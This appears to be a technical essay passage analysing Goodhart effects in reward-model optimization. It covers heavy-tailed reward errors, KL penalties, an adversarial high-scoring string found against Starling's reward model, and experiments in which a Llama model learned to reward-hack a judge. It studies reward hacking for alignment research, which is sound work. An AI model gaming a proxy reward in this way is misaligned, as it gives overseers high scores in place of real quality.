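The shape of the error distribution decides whether independent errors are harmless. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved results for both kinds of tail. If the proxy reward has a tail heavier than exponential, some policies have an arbitrarily high mean reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To construct one, give the outputs with a reward above t a total probability of c/t. This adds at least about c to the mean reward, while the KL divergence is roughly

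(c/t) · ln[1/(reference probability of a reward above t)]

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. If the heavy tail comes from the errors, nearly all outputs are still ordinary and the true value hardly changes.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are independent and light-tailed and true value has no upper bound, the optimal policy's mean true value grows without limit as T goes to zero. This corresponds to the unfrozen phase, where the mean is σ_v²/T, continuing to zero temperature. With a finite number of outputs, freezing limits the mean true value.

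When errors are heavy-tailed, condensation happens before the true value has improved much. Suppose a million outputs have Gaussian true values with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of an error above x falls as x^(−3). The largest error is then about 100, and the weight jumps to the highest-scoring output at a temperature of about 7. Just above that temperature, the mean true value is only 0.14. The highest-scoring output ranks first almost entirely because of its error, so its true value averages close to zero, about the same as a random draw from the reference model. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" for this outcome, in which optimization doesn't improve the true value.

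Kwa and colleagues also measured two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did those that a smaller model gave to random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were normal too. A sample of 16,000 reaches only about four standard deviations above the mean, so they also searched for high-scoring strings. The best one scored 1.9 above the average for Llama's outputs and had a surprisal of 1,340 nats. Producing it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by only 0.02.

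At moderate temperatures, the KL penalty for always producing the string exceeds the gain, but the KL coefficient can be very small. At T = 0.001, the penalty would be 1.34 and the gain 1.9, so this policy would score higher on the objective than the unchanged reference model. Other policies might score higher still. A light tail in ordinary samples therefore does not guarantee that the optimum at such a small coefficient consists of good outputs.

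Later work mostly agrees about ordinary samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and it had to add heavy tails artificially for its experiments. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the reward tail separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found that it varied widely. However, their rewards have a maximum, and they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to it. Kwa and colleagues mean almost the opposite, so the two findings do not conflict.

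### When errors depend on true value

The weakest assumption in these models is that errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. In earlier experiments, Leo Gao and colleagues found that optimizing a reward model too far lowers true quality. Independent light-tailed errors can't cause this, so Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on true value. They also say that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the ones they measured.

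Dependence alone is not enough to produce a rise followed by a fall. If value and error are jointly Gaussian with covariance c, the mean true value above T_c is

(σ_v² + c)/T

and it levels off at T_c as before. The numerator is the covariance between true value and proxy under the reference model. If it is positive, lowering the temperature never reduces the true value, although the gain may be small. For example, let the error have twice the standard deviation of the true value and a correlation of −0.4 with it. The winners among a million outputs are then only about 0.6 standard deviations better than average in true value, to leading order. With a correlation of −0.6, they are about 0.65 worse than average, but then the proxy was misleading from the start.

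True value can rise at first and then decline only if its relation to the proxy changes at high scores, as it does when exploits take over. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which greater accuracy for some outputs makes the result worse. True value is a standard Gaussian, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 if the true value lies between −1 and 1, but is zero otherwise. The highest scores then belong to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, because excellent outputs have no error to raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value goes to 0 as the score threshold rises, but the limit is 1, since a mediocre output with a higher true value needs a smaller error to pass. Their main point still holds, because the average true value would grow without limit if the errors had a standard deviation of 2 for every output.

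Outcomes can be worse if the worst outputs have the largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of the strong form in which true value is never negative, errors have a power-law tail, and low-value outputs tend to have larger errors. As the score threshold rises, the average true value falls to zero, the lowest possible value. An output that survives condensation under such a reward would be among the worst available.

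Experiments with language models have not yet shown which kind of dependence is typical. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge model with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every setting. If a switch between two populations caused the hacking, it would have to occur at a coefficient above 0.1, because all five runs showed hacking. The runs may also have stopped before reaching the Gibbs policy.
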